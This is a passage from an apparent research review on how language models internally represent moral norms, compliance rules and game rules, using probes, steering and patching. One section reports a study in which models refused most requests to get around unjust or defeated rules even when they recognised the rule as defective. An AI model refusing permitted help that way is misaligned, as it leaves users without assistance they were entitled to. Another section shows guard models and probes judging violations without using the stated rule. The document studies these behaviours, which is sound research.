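A steering experiment also supports this conclusion. The researchers took pairs about non-moral norms and subtracted the average hidden state for the unacceptable versions from the average for the acceptable ones. Adding this direction three quarters of the way through each model raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40% to 240% of the usual gap between the two versions of a pair. The direction was similar to one calculated from moral pairs, with a cosine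 of 0.72 to 0.94 between them.

Adding the direction increased the scores of both better and worse versions, so it might make models more likely to use words such as "good" regardless of the phrase. The film-review direction of Sadhu and colleagues raised a similar doubt.

### What the features detect

Sparse autoencoders gave a different result from the attention heads. Liga and colleagues searched 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models, for features that responded more to the difference between the two versions of a moral pair than to the difference in a neutral pair. For one autoencoder, at layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, they then swapped the prompts' endings. The table shows the average activation of the 91 features selected from that autoencoder.

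| Phrase | Ending | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | A neutral ending, usually "typically" | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

A neutral phrase with "morally" activated the features far more than a moral phrase with "typically", and the same pattern appeared on the new pairs. When "morally" was present, descriptive phrases activated the features 70–99% as much as moral phrases did, depending on the autoencoder. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to 1–33% of its former level.

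The word's position also mattered. When "Morally speaking" came at the start of the sentence, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. When the cue came at the end, "socially" activated them about half as much as "morally" did, and "logically" about a third as much. The researchers measured the features at the last token, so the features seem to respond mainly to the kind of word in that position.

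This finding may reflect the limits of the autoencoders more than the models themselves. An autoencoder only approximates a hidden state, and these missed most of the difference between the two versions of a pair. In 13 of the 14 cases, their approximations of that difference with the cue were on average worse than assuming no difference. They could not have shown any signal for moral content in the part they missed.

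In a further search, the researchers compared moral pairs directly with pairs about other norms. For comparison, they also counted features that separated some of the other kinds of norm from one another, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features separating moral pairs from the others than separating the other kinds from one another, but only three did when the word was left out. Including "morally" may bring out a distinction that is otherwise no sharper than those among other norms. The word might also simply fit moral phrases better than phrases about other norms.

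### The kind of norm is still readable

The models could distinguish moral norms from other norms, although the heads treated them alike. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete "[phrase] is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81–92% of the phrases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

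Models also had this information when the prompt contained no cue. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the probability of each possible next word from an intermediate hidden state by treating the remaining layers as a linear function. They fitted lenses for the eight models with up to about 3 billion parameters. In these prompts, the estimated probability of words such as "morality" separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

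The lens also provides a direction for these moral words. Removing it, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11% in seven of the eight models. The preference on pairs about other norms weakened by about half as much or not at all, and descriptive pairs hardly changed. The direction comes from words for the standards, not from the test pairs, so it couldn't have been fitted to the test by accident. The effect is therefore probably real and somewhat specific to morality, but it is so small that a model without this direction still makes nearly the same moral judgments.

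Another result shows that being able to decode information from a component reveals little about what that component does. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the intended standard from the output of the ten selected heads. Its median accuracy was 83%, but a classifier trained on the output of ten random heads was just as accurate. Information about the kind of norm seems to be widely available in the model, including in heads that have little influence on the verdict.

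The classifiers might also have recognised topics instead of standards, since moral phrases more often mention stealing or children. To test this, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences. In one set, a driver leaves a child's seatbelt unfastened in the moral version and their own unfastened in the prudential version. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin 90% of the time.

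This rules out the possibility that the classifier only tracks a broad topic such as driving, but it could still be detecting the presence of another person. A classifier that had learned to associate morality with harm to someone else would also choose the child's seatbelt. Harm to others is arguably part of what makes the case moral. To tell whether the classifier detects morality or only other people, a researcher would need moral cases that involve no one else, or harmless breaches of manners towards another person.

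The twins also cast doubt on whether some apparently moral neurons (units of the small network in each layer) are specific to morality. In four Llama models, removing the neurons that best separated moral from other norms weakened moral preferences by 5–9% and left other preferences almost unchanged. But on the twins, removing these neurons affected the moral and prudential versions about equally. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of danger rather than to whether the standard is moral or prudential.

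### Directions for care, loyalty and other moral concerns

Other researchers have used moral foundations theory to look for divisions within morality. This psychological theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. If each concern has its own direction in a model, a general sense of good and bad would not fully explain how the model represents morality.

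Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from published one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing when another student forgets her lines, and used a language model to expand each category to about 200. They found a direction for each moral foundation by difference of means. They mainly compared moral violations with breaches of social norms, drawing on Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. Social breaches are a better control for this purpose than neutral text, because both sides of the comparison then describe breaches.

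The control is still incomplete. Yu and colleagues checked the length and emotional tone of their scenarios and considered the lengths comparable. But loyalty scenarios averaged 14.7 words and social-norm scenarios 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. If lengths follow a normal distribution, length alone would separate loyalty scenarios from social-norm scenarios with an AUROC of about 0.88, and care scenarios from social-norm scenarios with an AUROC of about 0.81. Scenarios with similar tone may also differ in seriousness. For example, mocking someone may be a worse offence than an awkward breach of convention, even if its description uses no more negative words.

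A test on new text reduces the concern about length. The researchers applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to find the directions. Separation was significant but modest for every foundation in all seven base models. The median AUROC ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the layer that worked best on the same posts. The researchers describe the comparison posts as social-norm posts in some places and as non-moral in others. If the posts were non-moral, this test shows only that the directions separate moral text from other text, not that they separate moral norms from conventional ones.

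Yu and colleagues also steered models along each direction while the models answered a questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell with how much of the direction was added. But for each combination, they chose the layer where steering moved the score most in the expected way. They also tested each direction only on questions about its own foundation, so the experiment can't show that the care direction, for example, affects answers about care more than answers about fairness. Xu and Sun's comparison with a competing vector could test this.

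In a follow-up, the researchers steered 14 models along the difference between care and authority and measured their answers to a general questionnaire on values. This test was more demanding because they predicted effects in opposite directions, such as higher scores for benevolence and lower scores for conformity. They made six predictions for each model, and 64 of the 84 were correct. This suggests that the direction carries some information about the two foundations. But two of the six scores are combinations that include the other four, so there were fewer than 84 independent tests.

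### What the moral directions share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained a probe for each of six moral foundations in three OLMo models, which have between 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones that matched them in topic, length and grammar. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer of the smallest model, though with only 16 test sentences for each foundation.

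The main result is the average cosine between the six directions, which was about 0.26 in the smallest model. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector of moral text, and close to 0 if the foundations were unrelated. If every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.26, about 26% of each direction's squared length would lie along a single shared direction, and the rest would be specific to the foundation.

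To test whether the shared part was moral, the author built six more directions in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013. In another comparison, six non-moral directions had an average cosine of 0.53 when they all used the same set of neutral sentences. Each sentence therefore needs its own match, because anything peculiar to a shared neutral set enters every direction and makes the concepts look related.

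The gap between 0.26 and 0.013 is large, but the choice of controls favours the moral interpretation. Care, fairness and loyalty are related concepts, while there is no reason to expect tense, topic and sentiment to share a direction. A closer control would use six related concepts from another domain, such as six emotions. The author acknowledges that the shared part might be emotional or evaluative charge, but did not run the control that would settle this. Testing breaches of etiquette and prudence would be even more useful, because it would show whether the shared part is specific to morality or common to norms in general. The heads in the 14-model study suggest that at least some of it would not be specific to morality.

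The model also didn't group moral text mainly by foundation. When the author clustered hidden states without the labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations. Agreement peaked at 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can therefore find a direction for loyalty even though loyalty explains little of the variation between moral sentences.

Directions from a second dataset of 30 published scenarios agreed only weakly with the original ones, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. The cosines were positive for every foundation, and their low values may partly reflect noise, since each foundation had only five scenarios. Still, it is unclear how much of each direction reflects the concept and how much reflects the texts used to find it.

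The two foundation studies disagree about how some of the foundations relate to each other. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from the other foundations in 12 of their 14 models, whereas *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that care and sanctity clustered together more consistently than any other pair. The studies used different models and comparison texts, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Neither study found the division that the theory predicts between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups. Yu and colleagues also found that loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model, which weakens their claim that the foundations are highly separable.

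### Do the findings conflict?

Differences between models can't fully explain why one study found shared components and another found distinct moral directions. Liga and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both examined Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A more likely explanation is that they compared different things. Suppose that a hidden state has the form

h = k + yv

where k depends on the kind of matter, such as care or etiquette, y is how acceptable the act is, and v is a direction for good and bad that all kinds share. The two versions of one of Liga and colleagues' pairs concern the same kind of matter, so k cancels:

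h(better) − h(worse) = (y₁ − y₂)v

The foundation directions of Yu and colleagues come from comparing different kinds of matter. If ȳ is the average acceptability of each set, then

mean(care) − mean(social norms) = (k₁ − k₂) + (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)v

This difference keeps k, so it would be distinct for each foundation even if the model judged every act along v. It also contains some of v if the breaches of care are more serious than the breaches of social norms. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. It would represent whether an act concerns care or manners but judge the act mostly with shared components. The 14-model study found both patterns, since its models could name the standard at stake while the ten heads contributed equally to moral and other verdicts.

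In the real model, removing the moral-word direction slightly weakened moral verdicts, so k and the verdict are not fully independent. A conflict would arise only if the foundation directions had a strong and selective effect on moral verdicts. The questionnaire doesn't show this, because agreeing that compassion is important is different from judging an act. Liga and colleagues came closer to showing it by steering along the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. This made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral, but it lowered the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike.

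A more direct test would add Yu and colleagues' care direction while a model judges the crying child, the tent and the party host. If only the verdict on the child changed, the direction would carry moral content that the model uses. If all three changed equally, it would act as another direction for good and bad.

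## Does a signal that detects violations depend on the rule?

Whether an act is a violation depends on the rule as well as the act, so a detector of violations should change its output when the rule changes and the act stays the same. Researchers can test this by giving the detector the same scenario with the right rule, a wrong rule, and no rule. Two studies from 2026 ran this test on probes, guard models and general-purpose language models. On ordinary compliance cases, changing the rule made little difference to their outputs.

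### One act under two rules

Sadhu and colleagues' audit of compliance detectors used the case of a bank that runs only simplified checks on a dormant account holding $2,500. Rule A allows simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and on dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Rule B swaps the two limits.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
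| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule occurs once with each verdict, and so does each scenario. A detector that uses only the rule or only the scenario therefore can't do better than chance. Neither can a detector that scores the two separately and adds the scores, because then

s(A, retail) + s(B, institutional) = s(A, institutional) + s(B, retail)

The two violations have the same total score as the two compliant cases, so no threshold can separate them, and the AUROC within the table is exactly 0.5. To succeed, a detector has to combine the rule with the scenario by identifying the account type, finding the limit for that type, and comparing it with the balance.

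If we delete the rule, the text no longer determines whether the bank did anything wrong. A detector that still gives the right answer must be relying on something other than the rule.

### Deleting the rule costs the probe nothing

The audit, from August 2026, mainly examined a difference-of-means direction in Llama-3.2-1B's activations at the last token. The cases came from OmniCompliance, a dataset of rules and scenarios based on regulatory enforcement. They covered 20 domains, including privacy, finance and online platform policies. The researchers first removed a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine, because it revealed the verdict. They then altered the rule or deleted part of the text, and fitted a new direction for each condition.

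| Text | AUROC, probe | AUROC, random directions | AUROC, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.714 | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.719 | 0.931 |
| Shuffled rule and scenario | 0.955 | 0.713 | – |
| Rule from another domain and scenario | 0.955 | 0.712 | – |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.527 | 0.588 |

Deleting or replacing the rule caused no significant drop in any domain. Deleting the scenario caused one in 19 of the 20.

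The random directions score well above 0.5 because the researchers picked the best layer for them too, as they did for the probe. The probe therefore beats the random directions by about 0.24, although it beats 0.5 by about 0.45. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe should significantly beat the best simple baseline, such as word counts or the film-review direction, in at least 12 domains, but it did so in 11.

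The result held in four other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, where deleting the rule lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.004, though two Qwen models had significant drops in two domains each. The result also held for rules from real professional codes in finance, law and medicine.

These figures show that a probe can predict the verdict from the scenario alone, but the original direction may still have depended on the rule. The researchers fitted a new direction for each condition, so a probe trained without the rule could learn to rely on the scenario instead. If every violation in the data sounds bad, this test would give the same result even for a model that applies rules perfectly. Word counts predicted the verdict better without the rule, which also suggests that the problem is partly in the data.

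### Cases that the scenario cannot settle

The audit therefore included two sets of cases in which the scenario alone doesn't determine the verdict. One set has 208 pairs, each combining the same scenario with a rule that permits the act and a rule that forbids it. On these pairs, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.502, and the equivalent directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.504 and 0.489. This is much more direct evidence that the directions don't depend on the rule, because the researchers did not refit them.

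Logistic probes trained on the pairs did far better, with an AUROC of 0.874 in the 1B model and 0.943 in Llama-3.1-8B. But in these pairs the forbidding rule always goes with a violation, so a probe can succeed by detecting forbidding rules without using any information about the scenario. The last token's hidden state evidently contains some information about the rule's content, though the original direction does not reflect it.

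The other set removes this shortcut. It contains 200 groups of four cases across eight domains, built like the bank example. The correct verdict always follows from comparing two numbers. The table compares AUROC on these crossed cases with AUROC on the ordinary ones.

| Detector | Ordinary cases | Crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.952 | 0.501 |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.943 | 0.535 |
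| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0.901 | 0.507 |
| Word counts | 0.896 | 0.500 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.500 |

Training new probes on the crossed cases helped a little in the larger models, with an AUROC of 0.616 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.670 for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 probe got all four cases right in 11% of the groups, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing each case independently. In the 1B model, new probes stayed at chance.

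When Llama-3.1-8B could reason step by step before giving its verdict, its AUROC rose from 0.507 to 0.849, and it got all four cases right in 74% of a sample of about 40 groups. The cases are therefore solvable, and the model can apply the rules when it reasons first.

This improvement also suggests another explanation for the failures. The limit in each rule depends on the type of account, and applying the rule takes several steps. A detector that applied the rule with the wrong limit would score no better than one that ignored it. The crossed cases show that the detectors fail to combine the rule with the scenario, but not whether they would also fail with a simpler rule.

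### Information about the rule that the verdict does not use

Sadhu and colleagues could also decode from the hidden states, with a score of 0.90, whether the rule concerns the same topic as the scenario. The direction that carried this information was unrelated to whether the case was a violation, so a model can represent that a privacy rule accompanies a privacy case without this affecting the violation signal.

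The researchers also tried to build a direction that would have to depend on the rule. They used training contrasts in which the rule varied but the acts sounded equally bad, and removed the part that overlapped with the model's direction for refusing requests. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.605, lower than random directions in 19 of the 20 domains, and deleting the rule still made no difference. Only one method was tested, and another might work better because the larger models showed a weak signal in the crossed cases.

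Probing only the last token may be part of the problem. The scenario normally comes after the rule, so the last token is at the end of the scenario. When the researchers put the rule last, AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end of the text made the probe misclassify 72% of the violations it had detected, while an opposing sentence at the start had almost no effect. The direction seems to depend heavily on the tone of the final words. Probing the rule's tokens instead might recover more information about the rule.

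### Which detectors the finding covers

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify text according to a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule, so their verdicts can't depend on it. Their failure therefore isn't evidence about guards that do receive rules. The main evidence about those guards comes from Latent Policy Guard, a model with 4 billion parameters that takes a list of policies as input.

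The researchers gave this guard 200 violations from the crossed cases, each with the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. It flagged 182. They then changed the list of rules and counted how many of the 182 verdicts switched to "safe".

| Change to the list | Verdicts that switched |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the rule that permits the act | 7.1% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

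The guard's verdict therefore often depends on whether a rule on the matter is present, but hardly at all on whether that rule permits the act. The permissive version can be very similar to the original. In the bank example, the two differ only in which limit goes with which account. The guard's developers had already found a related weakness in two other guards that receive rules. Removing the violated rule changed those guards' verdicts in only 64% and 36% of cases.

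The audit's conclusion thus applies to last-token probes and to detectors that give an immediate verdict on written regulations, but not to models that reason before answering. For guards that receive the rule, the evidence comes mostly from a single model.

### Do full models ignore the rule too?

A model could use the rule to reach its verdict even if one direction does not reflect it. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (October 2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues therefore asked five models directly whether a case complied with a rule, using about 3,900 cases from the same 20 domains. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another domain, or changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

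| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The four general-purpose models were right about 90–92% of the time with the original rule. Llama Guard 3 was right only 51% of the time because it called almost every case compliant, so its low rates of change are weak evidence of how it handles rules.

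The researchers compare these rates with the roughly 50% expected if the verdicts before and after the change were unrelated. This baseline is weak because any model whose verdicts depend on the scenario will change fewer than that. A more useful baseline is the number of verdicts that should change. About half the cases are violations, and many of those would not violate an unrelated rule from another domain. A model that judged only by the supplied rule should therefore have changed its verdict on many of them, but swapping the rule changed no more than 12% of all verdicts.

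Some of this may be because many of the rules are real laws, which a model may have learned in training and may apply even when the prompt omits them. Another possible reason is that the prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may sometimes have removed the relevant clause.

Sadhu and colleagues also examined cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2–5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73–100% of those verdicts. They conclude that when a verdict depends on the rule, models follow it closely.

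This result is less impressive because the cases were chosen so that removing the right rule changed the verdict, and swapping in another rule also removes the right one. Only six cases met this condition for all four models, so most of the cases probably reflect one model's uncertainty rather than a real need for the rule. Still, the result shows that the right rule sometimes makes a difference that an unrelated rule does not.

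Sensitivity to the rule also varied by dataset. Averaged over the three changes, Llama-3.3-70B changed 8% of its verdicts on the regulatory cases, 26% on tasks from LegalBench, and 32% on ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a statement. On LegalBench the model did no better than guessing, so its verdicts may have changed because they were unstable. On ContractNLI it was right 79% of the time, so the changes there are better evidence that it responded to the rule.

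Two methods meant to make models rely more on the rule did not significantly improve accuracy on the insensitive cases. One had the models quote the relevant clause before answering, and the other steered two of the models along the compliance direction. But the two steered models already got about 92% of those cases right, so they had little room to improve.

The study also measured how far each change to the rule moved the hidden state along the audit's violation direction. The average shift was 13% to 23% of the average size of the score. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scores need not centre on zero. If compliant cases scored 110 and violations 90, for example, a 20% shift would equal the whole gap between them. Dividing the shift by that gap, as Klein does, would have been more informative.

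### When a stated norm does change the answer

Models rely much more on a stated norm when they have to say what someone should do and the scenario doesn't determine the answer. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 scenarios based on documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present. The true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the contradictory norm is that they do. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the true norm.

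| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The contradictory norm often led the models to answer incorrectly when they could have answered correctly from the country alone. Blocking later tokens from attending to that norm raised the share of correct answers in a sample from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. The higher rates are almost the same as those for prompts with no norm, so the models still had their knowledge of the country.

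Llama and Gemma followed false norms almost as often as true ones. When a norm opposed the answer they would otherwise have given, they adopted it about 85% of the time if it was true, and 74% and 77% of the time, respectively, if it was false. Qwen distinguished between the two more clearly, adopting opposing true norms 85% of the time and false ones 49% of the time.

The words around the norm also had a large effect. Only 5–8% of answers resisted the contradictory norm when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, but 43–91% resisted the same norm when the user expressed doubt about it. How readily a model follows a norm can thus depend on the authority the prompt gives that norm.

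Arif and colleagues then trained a probe to predict, before the answer began, whether the model would resist a contradictory norm. They tested it on norms outside its training data and ranked its scores within each country, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising countries whose norms the model often defends. The table gives the probe's AUROC.

| Input to the classifier | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
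|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Hidden state, norm without country | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| Hidden state, norm with country | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |

The probe clearly does better than word counts. It also works about equally well on questions that the model can answer correctly from the country alone, so it isn't just detecting whether the model knows the custom. But most of its success doesn't require the country, so the probe must depend largely on the norm and how the model processes it, not on a conflict between the norm and the country.

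To isolate that conflict, the researchers calculated an interaction from four hidden states:

I = h(country, norm) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither)

If the effects of the country and the norm simply added up, I would be zero. The same logic applies in the bank example, where separate scores for the rule and the scenario could not give the right verdicts. The researchers calculated I for true and contradictory norms and took the average difference as a direction, without using the models' answers.

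This direction predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.575 in Llama and Gemma and 0.731 in Qwen. All three models therefore seem to compare the stated norm with the country to some extent, but the comparison is clearly connected to the answer only in Qwen.

Fine-tuning the models on answers that followed true norms and corrected false ones made this signal much stronger. At the best layer, the AUROC for separating contradictory from true norms rose from 0.67–0.85 to 0.94–0.98. The models then resisted contradictory norms 85–93% of the time, including for countries outside the training data, but they followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before.

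### Refusing to help people break rules

A model's response can also depend on whether a rule deserves to be followed. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, April 2026) tested this with 1,290 requests for help evading a rule. In most of them, the rule did not deserve to be followed in that situation because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One type of request concerned a housing policy that discriminated against families. Control requests involved fair rules from legitimate authorities.

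Across 18 model configurations, models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about defeated rules. This figure includes answers that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but did not help the user do what they had asked. The models helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so their behaviour depended somewhat on the standing of the rule.

An automated check found that 57% of the requests about defeated rules called for potentially dangerous knowledge, which could explain many of the refusals. But the models still declined 59.6% of the remaining requests. Helping more often did not always reflect better judgment about rules. Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests about defeated rules, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the controls.

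The models discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of the defeated-rule cases, and in more than half of those where they declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise that a rule is defective without acting on that recognition. The 57.5% is probably too high, because the language model that classified the responses found such discussion more often than the human reviewers did. The models had only the user's account of the rule, which might justify some caution.

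The study did not examine hidden states, so it can't show whether the models represented fair and defeated rules differently before refusing, or whether a general signal for rule-breaking produced the refusals.

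## What do rules with known structure show?

Researchers who study social and legal rules often need annotators to supply the right answer, and they can't easily change the wording of a rule without changing the rule. Games, grammar and artificial instructions reduce both problems. A program can list every legal move in a board game, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. An experimenter can also rename every move and keep the rules, or change a rule and keep the names. Renaming moves goes further than the held-out vocabulary described earlier, because a new name needn't be a synonym of the old one.

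### Illegal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a small language model, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, that learned only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary consists of squares and has no words like "must" or "forbidden".

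The model nevertheless learned to play legally. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced OthelloGPT, reports that the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this using only the previous move, because a move's legality depends on the discs across the whole board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates an internal record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

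In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether the hidden states also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. They took positions from games of random legal play and replaced the next move with an illegal one. The replacements broke three different rules.

| Violation | Why the move is illegal | A simpler feature that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied square | There is already a disc on the square | The same move occurred earlier in the game |
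| No trapped discs | The square is empty, but the move traps nothing | In some cases, no disc is next to the square |
| Wrong turn | The move would trap discs only for the other player | None as simple as the other two |

A linear probe on the hidden state at the new move, taken after layer 5 in the researchers' numbering, separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.942. A second probe sorted moves into four classes (legal and the three kinds of violation) with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

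The legal and illegal versions of each position differ only in the last move, so the probe couldn't succeed by using the earlier board or the number of moves played. It also wasn't just detecting replaced moves, because in a separate check it couldn't distinguish one legal move from another in the same position (AUROC 0.488).

### What else could reveal an illegal move?

The simplest alternative explanation, that the probe detects repeated moves, can't account for most of its success. Discs never leave the board, and the model's vocabulary omits the four squares that start out occupied, so a move to an occupied square is always a repetition. A detector of repetition would identify this violation perfectly without any information about the board. But the four-class probe did worst on this violation. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right,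 was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.82 for the other three classes.

A probe could also use the location of the move. For example, nobody can legally play in a corner during the first few turns, because no disc is near it yet. A probe that learned which squares tend to be legal at each stage of the game could do better than chance without detecting whether the move traps any discs. A classifier given only the square and the move number would show how much this contributes.

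Violations of turn order are the best evidence that the probe uses more than such shortcuts. Detecting one requires information about the colours of the discs and whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues found that the model tracks the colours closely. They compared 1,000 moves that changed the colour of exactly one disc with other legal moves that did not change that disc. A board probe's score for the disc's owner differed by 14 logits between the two moves, so the model's record of the board follows the rule about trapped discs.

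The probe may instead detect unfamiliar moves, which is harder to rule out. OthelloGPT trained only on legal games, so it had never encountered an illegal move. The results of a second detector in the study are consistent with this explanation. That detector was not trained on labelled violations. It used only the distance between the hidden states at successive moves, compared with the usual distance at that stage of a game. It distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers measured the distance between sparse autoencoder features instead. Any unexpected move might produce an unusual distance.

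Researchers could separate illegality from unfamiliarity by training a model on games that leave out a legal move from after the opening, then checking whether a probe classes that move as illegal. To test for memorisation, *Emergent World Representations* built a similar set of 20 million games, which left out one of the four legal opening moves. The first section drew the same distinction between a rule and a habit. If every player avoided a legal move, a model trained on their games would have little reason to distinguish it from an illegal one.

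### Are the directions for different violations opposed?

The directions for the three violations all had negative cosines with one another. Cao and colleagues explain this by the fact that each move belongs to only one class. But the calculation itself tends to produce negative cosines. The researchers subtracted the average weight vector from the vector for each class:

uᵢ = wᵢ − w̄

The four resulting vectors add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/3, whatever the probe has learned. The negative values therefore don't show that the model represents the violations as opposites.

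The "legal" direction from the four-class probe also had a cosine of −0.83 with the "illegal" direction from the two-class probe. This mainly shows that the two probes found similar boundaries between legal and illegal moves. The study did not steer the model along any of these directions, so it is unclear whether they affect which moves the model makes.

### The same game with new names

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a small model on two versions of Othello that had the same rules but different names for the moves, so the same token stood for different squares. They then searched each version separately and found a direction for each fact about the board, such as "this square holds my disc".

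The two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. But after the researchers rotated one set to fit the other as well as possible, the average rose to 0.98. Such a fit improves the match even between random directions, but it raised their average to only 0.68. The researchers also fitted a single rotation to the hidden states. When they applied it while the model processed a game in one version, the model predicted the right moves for the other version almost perfectly at every layer except the last.

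The model had the same structure for both versions but in different directions, which complicates the use of new vocabulary as a control. A probe trained on one version would probably have failed on the other, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the probe detected only tokens.

Chawla and colleagues also changed the rules while keeping the names. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Many openings are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. The researchers found a mechanism in the middle layers that carries information about which game is being played. Steering it changed which rules the model applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control did not. This is close to what a direction for a rule should do, since the moves in the opening are the same under both sets of rules.

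### Separating the condition from the answer

OthelloGPT learned its rules during training, whereas a legal case often requires someone to apply a rule they have just read. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied a simple version of this task. Their main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt gave the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to complete the answer.

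The model has to evaluate the condition and then choose the corresponding word. To locate these two steps, the researchers used activation patching, as Liga and colleagues did for attention heads. In this case, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the last token's hidden state from a different prompt. Later layers could still use information from the original prompt's earlier tokens, including the original rule.

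The table shows the design, with 7 and 2 as example numbers. The last two columns give the answer we would expect after patching the hidden state into a run on the original prompt.

| Source of the hidden state | Condition | Answer in that prompt | If the state carries the condition | If the state carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 7 | True | dog | dog | dog |
| Original rule, 2 | False | cat | cat | cat |
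| Swapped rule ("cat, otherwise dog"), 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, 2 | False | dog | cat | dog |

The two explanations predict different answers in the last two rows, so those rows decide between them. In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The hidden state from the third row changed the answer in 0% of cases, and the one from the fourth row changed it in 97–100%. From layer 23, the pattern reversed, and the hidden state from the third row changed the answer in 99% of cases and the one from the fourth in none.

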